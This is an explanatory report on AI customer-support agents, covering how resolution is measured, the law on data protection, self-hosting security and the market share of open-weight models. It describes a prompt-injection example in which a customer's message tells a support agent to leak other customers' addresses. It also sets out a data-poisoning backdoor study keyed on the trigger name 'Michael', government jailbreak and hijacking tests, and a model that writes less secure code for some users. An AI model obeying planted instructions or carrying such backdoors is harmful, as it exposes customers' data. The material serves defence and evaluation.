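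Some of the customers whose conversations Intercom counts as resolved have given up. Intercom says it counts and bills a conversation when a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. A conversation also counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person but leaves without giving the details that the client has set Fin to collect first. Intercom does not count a conversation in which Fin only asked a question and got no reply, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

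Reid said that in each test Intercom checks that confirmed resolutions don't fall while assumed ones rise, to avoid building "a deflection machine" that drives customers away. This check works well for comparing two models on the same traffic, because customers who give up are counted for both, but it doesn't show that 73.1% of customers had their problem solved.

Clients who checked Fin's resolutions themselves got very different results. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved 9 of those 16. The post gives the true rate as 12.5%, although the remaining 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. Either figure is less than half the 40% that Intercom's software reported. Another client, with about 2,000 conversations a month, found only a handful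 wrongly marked as resolved in several audits. In most of those conversations, Fin's advice had been sound, but the customer had not followed it or had not liked it.

The second client was replying to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), which describes a gap in the rule about returning customers. Intercom cancels a resolution only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so the resolution stands if a customer tries Fin's advice, fails, and phones three days later. evidueMaker, who was planning a product to audit such cases, asked how often this happens, and no one in the thread had a figure. One user said a company could find out by matching customers' email addresses and phone numbers across its systems and reading a sample of the repeat contacts within three and seven days.

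The stakes are higher when Fin takes actions such as issuing refunds. If it tells the furniture shop's customer that her refund is on its way, she may leave satisfied even if the refund never went through. Another user in the thread suggested checking every such conversation against the payment system's records.

Some clients don't mind the looser count. A consultant who sets up Fin for other companies said that over half of the cases at the software business where he had worked came from user errors or unread documentation. He cared more about keeping those cases away from staff than about whether Fin had solved each one, though he still thought the price made an audit worthwhile.

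### A field experiment at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues, most of them at universities and one at Alibaba, studied 647 support workers and 680,676 chats at Alibaba's Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent on the standard chats and answer the rest themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Unlike Intercom's count, the study covered how long each chat lasted, the customer's rating out of five, and whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

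On standard chats, the AI agent cut the average length by 16.8% and made no clear difference to repeat contact, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Ratings on the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points because the workers switched between customers less often. Since standard chats were a small part of the total, the average length across all chats fell by only 3.2%, with no clear change in quality.

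The study also examined how the AI agent's 11,069 chats ended, and matched each with a similar chat that a person handled from the start.

| How the chat ended | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Software passed on a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
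| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Software detected an upset customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |

The first row comes closest to what Intercom would call a resolution. These customers needed no human help and came back no more often than customers who had spoken to a person, yet they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's manner, since it apparently solved as many problems. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the drop reflects only those who left a rating. Still, it suggests that people can dislike a service that has a high resolution rate. McCabe says post-training improves the judgement and pleasantness of replies, but the experiment included only one model, so it could not test this claim.

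Repeat contact was common whether the AI or a human agent answered. Across the whole experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. The AI finished 35% of its chats alone. If those chats did no better than average, the AI settled the problem for a week in only about 20% of its chats. Human agents' results would also be much worse by this measure, so a company that judges its AI by repeat contact has to judge its staff the same way.

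The last row has the most practical use. When workers took over only after the software noticed that a customer was upset, they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, and more of those customers had to come back. Workers who stepped in early did better. A model's ability to hand over in time may therefore matter as much as its ability to answer more questions, and Reid gave the same reason for training Fin's models to hand over.

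A second Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), tested AI that helps human agents instead of replacing them. Of five groups of agents, the first replied about 12% faster with the AI, while the fifth replied more slowly and its customers were more likely to return within ten minutes. An average over all agents would have hidden this difference, just as one resolution rate for thousands of clients can hide the result for a client like bosbeest.

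### Decagon's small models and the case for speed

Decagon went further than Intercom in replacing general models. In March 2026 it wrote that over 80% of its model traffic ran on models it had trained itself. In July its chief executive wrote in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* (Zhang, 2026) that about 90% of its workloads ran on open models. The two figures are poor evidence of how fast the share grew, because Decagon may not have trained all the open models it uses.

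Zhang says Decagon moved to open-weight models because it "had no other option". It needed small, fast models because, he says, nobody will use a support agent that takes eight seconds a turn. Small models were not good enough without heavy training on each task, and the frontier labs did not offer a small model that Decagon could train as it wished. He calls the cost savings real but secondary. He also uses Decagon's experience to explain why open models' share of business spending has fallen.

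The eight-second figure fits phone calls better than text chat. Fin's median wait before the first word was seven seconds in March 2025, down 60% from its peak, and Tabacof reported that Fin was already handling over half of all resolutions for many clients. Callers notice a pause more than people typing do. They talk over the agent or hang up when it goes quiet, according to Together AI, which hosts Decagon's voice models.

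Together AI says the work cut delay from seconds to under 400 milliseconds for 95% of turns, even with inputs of tens of thousands of tokens. Much of the gain came from speculative decoding, in which a very small model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Checking several tokens takes about as long as writing one, because the chip reads the main model's parameters only once. Decagon trained its own guessing models on conversations like the ones it handles, so their guesses are right more often.

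The same case study puts Decagon's cost per turn at nearly a sixth of the cost with closed models like GPT-5 mini. Both Decagon and Together AI, which sells the hosting, have a commercial interest in this figure. The case study also gives Decagon's average "deflection rate" as more than 80%. This is higher than Fin's 73.1%, but the figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because deflection usually means only that the customer never reached a person, and the companies serve different clients.

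Zhang's argument is strong evidence of why one company chose open models, but weaker evidence that others must, because it depends on what the labs sell. Reid expects the labs to offer more ways to train their models for a customer's task. Intercom agrees with Zhang's company more on training than on model size. Its Apex model has hundreds of billions of parameters and still responded faster than the frontier models, so a fast model doesn't always have to be small.

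### Where these models run

Decagon, like Intercom, runs models on other companies' machines. It uses Together AI for its voice models, and Microsoft says it hosts standard and fine-tuned models for Decagon on Azure. Decagon has also named Modal, another hosting company, as a partner for running compact open models. A company that buys either vendor's agent therefore shares its customers' messages with the vendor and usually a host, while a company that calls a frontier lab's API directly might share them only with the lab.

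Companies that spend at least $250,000 a year can use Apex through Intercom's API, but they still send their text to Intercom's servers because Intercom doesn't offer the model for download.

Airbnb runs its customer support models on its own hardware, but it has engineers who can rework how a model is split across chips. Zhang found that small models need heavy training before they satisfy his clients, and he thinks most organisations lack the staff, data or volume to make that training worthwhile. A smaller company that wants to keep its customers' messages on its own machines can download a capable small model today, but it will have to either do the training that Decagon does for its clients or accept weaker answers.

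## Sensitive data: laws, contracts, incidents and security tests

The law rarely forces companies to keep client data on their own machines, although they often assume it does. Most privacy rules in Europe and the United States let a business send personal data to an outside model provider if it signs the right contract and checks the provider first. That takes work, and a contract cannot prevent every loss of control over the data.

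### What the law requires

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the furniture shop is a controller because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. A model provider that handles the data on the shop's behalf is a processor. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and it requires the two to sign a contract. According to ISW Legal's *Article 28 — Processor*, the contract covers the subject and duration of the work, the controller's instructions, confidentiality, security and the use of further processors.

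The provider also has to delete or return the data when the work ends, and it needs the shop's permission to bring in another company. A shop that uses Fin, which may pass text on to Anthropic, therefore needs terms that cover both. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies ready-made clauses for such contracts.

The GDPR forbids a shop from sending the data to a provider without a contract. The provider also breaks the rules if it uses the data for its own purposes without the shop's authorisation, such as to train a general model. This may be why Intercom excludes clients with EU-hosted data from its training.

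Further rules apply to sending data outside the EU. The shop can send it freely to a country that the Commission has approved and, since 2023, to American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's highest court struck down the two earlier EU–US arrangements in 2015 and 2020. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the current one, and the challenger appealed.

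If a provider has not joined the framework, the shop can sign a separate set of Commission clauses for foreign transfers. It must then judge whether the other country's authorities could override the clauses, and add protections if so. Encryption is the usual protection, but a model provider has to decrypt a message to answer it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2021 that it could not think of an effective technical measure for this situation.

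Keeping data on a European server doesn't fully protect it from American authorities if an American company runs the server. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need legal authority, normally a warrant for the content of messages. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not a sufficient reason to release European data unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider can face conflicting duties. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

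Neither law stops a European shop from using an American provider. The shop can reduce the risk by making sure the provider stores nothing. If it runs the model on its own machines, investigators have no provider to approach for the messages.

The United States has a similar rule for health data. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers clinics, insurers and the contractors who handle patient records for them. It therefore covers a hospital's helpline but not a furniture shop whose customer mentions her back operation. According to the law firm Hunton, the US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud services allows a hospital to process patient records in the cloud if it and the cloud provider sign a business associate agreement, which limits how the provider may use the records and requires it to protect them.

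The department regards sharing patient records with a cloud provider without such an agreement as a violation, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Encrypting the records first doesn't remove the requirement, because a provider is a business associate even if it cannot read what it holds, according to Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud*. The customer and the provider can divide the security work. In an example from Bricker Graydon's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services*, the customer controls who can log in and the provider handles encryption. The guidance is older than today's chatbots, but a model provider that receives patient records fits its description of a cloud service.

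Lawyers and doctors also have a duty of secrecy that is separate from data protection law. Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence for them to reveal a client's or patient's secret, punishable by up to a year in prison. Since 2017 it has let them share secrets with an outside service provider as far as the service requires, but they must bind the provider to secrecy. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. Under the opinion, a standard sentence in the engagement letter does not count as informed consent.

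| Rule | When outside processing is allowed | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, processors | Written contract with a suitable provider | No contract, or a provider that ignores the shop's instructions |
| GDPR, foreign transfers | Approved country or company, or standard clauses and an assessment | Transfer with no legal basis |
| HIPAA | Business associate agreement | Sharing patient records without one |
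| German professional secrecy | Provider needed for the work and bound to secrecy | Revealing more than the service requires |
| CLOUD Act | Does not restrict the customer's choice | Does not forbid outside processing, but lets US authorities demand the data from the provider |

Stricter bans usually come from a client's contract or from government secrecy rules. A bank may forbid its law firm to share the bank's documents with any outside AI service, and the firm then has to run a model itself or do without one.

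### Two disputes over stored chats

A court can override a provider's deletion policy, as happened in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

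According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), this affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that used the API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or zero-retention API customers, because OpenAI had never stored the latter's text.

If the furniture shop had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept the woman's address and complaint well beyond the usual 30 days, because of a court order in a lawsuit unrelated to her or the shop. OpenAI appealed the order. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported that a new order of 9 October ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs from 26 September, with some exceptions. OpenAI said that month that it would continue to hold some data from April to September, which only a small legal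 and security team could open. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a separate sample of 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed.

This dispute is evidence that a provider's promise to delete data has an exception for legal orders, and that text the provider never stored is safe from such orders. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the saved logs leaked.

Bankruptcy can also change who holds the data. Character.AI, which ran a service where people talked to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The platform it put up for sale included the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child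 Safety Concerns* (2026). The sale also included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

The initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million under an agreement that did not limit how it could later use or pass on the data. The sale also needed a court order to move the chats without asking users again, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that were sensitive or written by minors.

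The final terms were somewhat better for users. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer plans to keep the service running and will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not under-18s' accounts or data. Character.AI denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. The deal needs court approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

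American bankruptcy law puts some limits on these sales. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal data, a sale that departs from the policy needs a privacy ombudsman and a court's approval. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override the GDPR or California's privacy law. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, a precedent from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, concerned the 2025 sale of a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers to a non-profit headed by its co-founder.

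Character.AI's users were consumers, but a business customer normally has a processor contract that requires the vendor to return or delete its data. The customer might have to enforce that contract in a bankruptcy court. A financially healthy vendor can also get a new owner, as Fin did when Salesforce bought it in September, so a shop should check what its contract allows a new owner to do.

### Running the shop's support model in-house

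If the furniture shop runs the model itself, no model provider stores its tickets. The shop then has to build and maintain several pieces of software, some of which can send data out.

The setup starts with the model server, a computer with a graphics card and a program that loads the weights and answers requests. A technician downloads the weights once, on a different machine, and checks that the file's digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published. The server should accept requests only from the help-desk software, and only with a password or key. Some popular model-serving programs, including Ollama, do not require a password by default.

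The model doesn't know the shop's delivery times or returns policy, so the shop adds document retrieval. Software splits the help articles into short passages, and a small second model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the woman writes about the disputed charge, the second model does the same with her message, and the software finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The second model has to run locally too, because an outside service would receive every customer's message.

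Access control determines what the model can look up. A language model can't reliably tell who is entitled to see a record, so the shop shouldn't rely on telling it to "only discuss this customer's orders". Ordinary software should fetch the orders linked to the woman's login and give the model nothing else. The shop should keep staff notes out of the passages the model searches to answer customers. If the model can issue refunds, a separate program should cap the amount and send larger refunds to a person for approval.

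The shop needs logs to find out why the model gave a wrong answer, but a log of full prompts creates a second copy of customer data. The shop can remove card numbers before writing the log, limit who can open it and delete entries after a few weeks. If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, staff must also check the logs and backups. Deletion becomes much harder once the shop has trained a model on her messages.

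The shop also has to install updates. The serving program needs security fixes, like any server software. New weights need more care, because a model that is better on average may handle refunds worse. The shop can run each new version on a few hundred old tickets, compare its answers with the current version's, and keep the old weights so that it can switch back.

Data can still leave this system in several ways.

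Telemetry is information that software sends back to its makers. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports usage statistics by default, such as the type of chip and model. The statistics do not include customers' messages, and an administrator can turn off the reporting. Crash reports and outside monitoring services can include more, such as pieces of prompts. The simplest protection is a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list.

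Outside tools receive whatever the model or the surrounding software sends them. The payment processor has to see the disputed charge, and a courier needs the address. A web search tool is riskier because the model writes the query and may include the customer's name.

An attacker can also exploit the agent's tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it send out sensitive data or run malicious code. A support agent is an easy target because it reads messages from strangers. Someone could write to the shop about a broken chair and add a line telling the agent to email them the last ten customers' addresses. Limiting which records the agent can read and where it can send data helps stop this, but running the model in the shop's own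 building does not.

Sensitive data can also leave an organisation through vendor maintenance. Many organisations would buy a ready-made system instead of building one, and the supplier may ask for remote access or a copy of the logs when something breaks. *Open-weight models power private AI on NetApp and Iterate.ai* (Stevens, 2026) describes one such product, the AIPod Mini, which combines NetApp's storage equipment with Iterate.ai's software. Speaking at NetApp's own conference, an Iterate.ai founder said the aim was to keep the model, hardware and data under the customer's control. A buyer would still need to know who can log in to the machine, and whether the supplier's engineers can see prompts when they do.

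### Keeping a frontier model

A company with sensitive data can also keep using a frontier model and limit what the lab receives or stores.

No-retention terms kept customers' text out of reach of the 2025 court order, but a customer needs to check them for each feature, because some features work by storing files or past conversations.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to frontier models. The lab doesn't give its weights to the buyer, so the model runs on machines the cloud company controls, and the buyer reaches it over a private connection. The contract can prevent the lab from seeing the buyer's text. This suits a company that already stores its customer records with the same cloud company, because no new outside firm handles the data.

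Confidential computing gives the customer a technical check on the host. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect text while the processor is working on it, so someone who controls the machine could read it in memory. A chip with confidential computing encrypts the memory or blocks access from outside a protected area, even by the cloud company's administrators. The chip also signs a statement of which software it has loaded. The customer's computer checks this statement and sends data only if the signature is valid and the software is the approved version.

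This protection depends on the chip's secret keys. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from Intel and AMD's protected areas by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The researchers could then forge the signed statements. The attacker must be able to open the machine, so confidential computing protects much better against a curious administrator than against a dishonest host.

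Some frontier models can run on the customer's own site. In 2025 Google began supplying Gemini for customers' data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, including a version for networks with no internet connection. Google protects the weights by sealing them inside the system, so customers hold their own data but cannot inspect or modify the model. These systems are aimed at governments and large companies, and small businesses are unlikely to buy them.

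A small local model can also remove personal details before the text goes to a frontier model. It would replace the woman's name with "Customer 1" and her street with "Address 1", and keep a list of what it changed. The frontier model writes a reply to Customer 1, and the shop's software puts the real name back. Finding names and addresses is a short, narrow task, and small specialised models did best on such tasks in controlled tests.

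Removing or replacing identifying details before sending data to a provider can reduce the legal restrictions on it. Under HIPAA, a cloud provider that receives only properly de-identified records is not a business associate. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes may not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people. It remains personal data for the sender that holds the list matching codes to names.

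The filter will miss some personal details, however. If it catches 99% of them and the shop has 10,000 conversations a month with three details in each, 300 names, addresses or phone numbers would still get through every month. Some messages also identify people without naming them, such as a complaint about a sofa ordered for the mayor's office. Removing too much causes problems too, because the model may need to know that a customer lives on an island to explain her delivery date.

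| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Whom the shop must trust |
|---|---|---|
| No-retention API | The lab keeps no copy, apart from stated exceptions | The lab |
| Frontier model through a cloud company | The lab doesn't see the text, if the contract provides for this | The cloud company |
| Confidential computing | The host's staff cannot read the text in memory | The chip's maker and whoever wrote the software |
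| Frontier model on the customer's site | The text can stay on the customer's network | The supplier's sealed software, and the customer's own staff |
| Local removal of personal details | The lab receives only what the filter leaves in | The filter, and the lab for the remaining text |

The shop could combine these by removing names locally and sending the rest under no-retention terms, so that any detail the filter misses goes to a lab that has promised not to keep it.

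### Exposed servers and tampered weights

Many people who run their own models have not taken basic security steps. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries were open to anyone on the internet. Nearly half offered models that could call other software. Many of the servers probably belonged to hobbyists on home connections, so it is unclear how many businesses were exposed. The same exposure on a shop's support server would let a stranger use the model for free, and perhaps the order-lookup tool as well.

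A weights file can itself be dangerous, because some older formats can contain code that runs when the server loads the file. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that hid malicious code in this way. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers, so a company can avoid this attack by refusing the older ones. It should also keep its own checked copy of the weights, since Hugging Face was the target of a hack in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

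Checking the file format doesn't reveal what a model has learned. An attacker can add training examples that give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that testing a suspicious set of examples separately before using it can miss the attack.

Researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, made for users with other names or no name, to the training data. After this change, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. With Google's Gemma-3-4b, the rate rose from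 0% to 98.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell from the suspicious examples whether German goes with the number task or the name Michael, because the two always appear together. Training tends to connect German with the task, and testers don't notice because the model isn't writing number lists when they test it in conversation. The ordinary examples include number lists without German, so they lead training to connect German with the name instead.

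The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was weaker. The training examples showed a model cheating to pass a test when instructed to do so. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the prompt included that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean. Under a normal instruction the rate did not change, so ordinary testing would not have found the problem.

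These were laboratory experiments on two small models, and the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Customers' messages are probably a poor way to deliver them, because an attacker who writes to the shop controls the question but not the reply that the model learns to give. Purchased training sets and specialised models made by strangers are a greater risk. The shop should test the finished model as well as the data, but it can only try the triggers it thinks of. The limits on records and refunds therefore matter more, because they work whether or not the model has a backdoor.

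### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and American agencies have tested several. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send the shop's tickets to China by themselves, but using a Chinese developer's own API sends the text to that developer. The tests of self-run models mainly check whether an attacker can manipulate the model and whether it behaves differently for different users.

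NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates", so the agency's parent department had a political interest in the result. The hijacking test is still relevant to a support agent that reads strangers' emails.

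Newer models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI then used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, so its results are closer to what a self-hosting company would see than results from Z.ai's API would be.

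The security company F5 ranks GLM-5.2 much lower. In July 2026 it scored the model 46.58 on its index of resistance to attacks, against 81.13 for a large Qwen model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The index covers both hijacking-style attacks and attempts to make a model produce forbidden content, which may explain part of the difference from CAISI's result. F5 sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. Still, the spread among the Chinese models is a good reason for a company to test the exact model it plans to use instead of judging it by country.

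A model can also treat users differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request came from an American defence contractor. This is a more serious warning for software teams than for the furniture shop, whose support agent writes replies rather than code.

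In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, whose support assistant runs on Qwen models, and from DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without saying where it came from. This also affects buyers. Intercom will not name the open-weight model that Apex is built on, so a client with a rule against Chinese models would have to ask Intercom for a written answer about the model's origin.

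The committees' chairmen, Republicans who compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, wanted to persuade Congress to act. Their evidence includes an account of attackers using a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Banks face that threat whichever model they use, so it is not a reason for a shop to avoid running DeepSeek.

### Is on-premise safer?

A business that keeps its data on its own premises is protected from some threats but not others, though sellers of private AI often treat this as the safe choice. A court order can't make OpenAI preserve messages it never received, and a bankrupt lab can't sell them. But the business's creditors or opponents in court can still seek its logs, and the logs could be sold if the business goes bankrupt.

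Self-hosting makes other threats worse. A shop that used to depend on a lab's security team now has to patch the server, check the weights, block outside access and watch for intruders. It also loses the lab's filters for detecting abuse. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, so a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls the shop's server could do the same.

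Replacing an outside provider with its own server changes the shop's work more than its legal responsibility. Under the GDPR the shop is the controller in both cases, and normally has 72 hours after learning of a serious breach to report it to the regulator. With an outside provider, it has a contract to rely on and may be able to claim compensation. With its own server, it has nobody else to claim from unless it bought the system from a supplier that accepted liability.

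Single incidents and laboratory tests can't give a breach rate, so this evidence doesn't show whether in-house or externally hosted models are safer on average. The better choice depends on which threat worries the company most and whether it has people to run the system. A hospital or law firm with a good IT department and a strict client may have strong reasons to keep the model in-house. A small shop with nobody to install security fixes would probably protect its customers better with a no-retention contract and a filter that removes their names.

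## Usage data and surveys: how widely open-weight models are used

Two widely quoted figures give opposite impressions of how much businesses use open-weight models. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that lets developers reach many labs' models through one connection. Open-weight models processed 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that August were also open-weight, according to Gillin. But in July Zhang, Decagon's chief executive, wrote that open models' share of business spending on language models had just fallen to 11%, from 19% a year earlier.

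### Many tokens, little money

Open-weight models can process most of the tokens and still receive a small share of the money, because they are cheap. Suppose developers buy 56 million tokens from open-weight models at $1 per million and 44 million from closed models at $10 per million. They pay $56 for the open-weight tokens and $440 for the closed ones, so open-weight models get 11% of the money. These prices are invented, and the two figures describe different buyers. One covers developers who can change models by editing one line of code, and the other covers large companies that often buy under contract.

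Vercel's actual August figures are close to the invented ones. Open-weight models accounted for 14% of estimated spending, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) calculates that closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token.

Open-weight models processed 29% of tokens in June but accounted for just under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July they processed 36% of tokens and accounted for 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Nearly all of the increase in spending share went to Moonshot and Zhipu, whose new Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

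Open-weight models have kept gaining share since August. In October, heise online (2026) reported that they had passed 70% of tokens on Vercel's gateway. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share on its platform rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

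A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of customers or tasks. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a person's request. In November agents made 21% of requests but used 79% of the tokens. A few companies that use agents heavily can therefore change token share substantially by switching to a cheap open model.

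Vercel calculates spending shares from the labs' list prices, which overstates what customers with negotiated discounts pay. OpenRouter's business is connecting customers to many labs, and Vercel offers the same service alongside its web hosting, so both gain when companies switch between models.

### Where the 11% came from

Zhang's figure matches one in *2025*, an annual report on business AI from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). A research firm surveyed 495 American decision-makers for the report between 7 and 25 November 2025, more than seven months before Zhang quoted the figure. In December 2025, the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens was 7%, below the survey's 11%. The two sources seem to conflict mainly because people compare a survey from before the surge with gateway data from after it.

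The 11% may have been a share of usage rather than spending. Survey respondents reported how much of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted their answers by the size of each company's applications, checked the result against published accounts where it could, and presented it as an approximate share of dollars. But a company that sends 11% of its work to much cheaper models spends less than 11% of its budget on them. Menlo's next report treats the 11% as a share of usage. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article about that report in China's National Business Daily, gives the spending share for September 2025 as 6%.

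The newer survey, which Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September 2026, covered nearly 400 American decision-makers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending. These shares are consistent with the average prices, which are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a company using 100 million tokens would pay about $2.50 for its 19 million open tokens and $57 for the rest, so open models would get 4.2% of its spending.

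Over the year, open models' share of usage rose but their share of spending fell, because their average price dropped by more than two-thirds. Businesses used 22.5 times as many open-model tokens as a year before, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Even at less than a third of the old price, this implies that total spending on open models still rose to nearly seven times its previous level.

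Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which benefits if buyers believe that significant spending stays with closed models. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, so it has some interest in the opposite conclusion.

| Source | Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols, from Vercel's data | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
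| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over a quarter |

The remaining gap between Menlo's 19% and the gateways' figures probably reflects differences in their customers. Large companies also seem to be using open-weight models more. The data company Databricks runs a gateway for thousands of businesses, and Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the open-weight share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The chart on Databricks' site comparing open-weight and closed models covers only models that Databricks hosts, a service it sells, so it leaves out customers' direct calls to labs.

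Another problem with surveys is that respondents may not know the answer. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers organisations with at least 100 employees, and 27% of those that answered the question could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

### Open does not mean small

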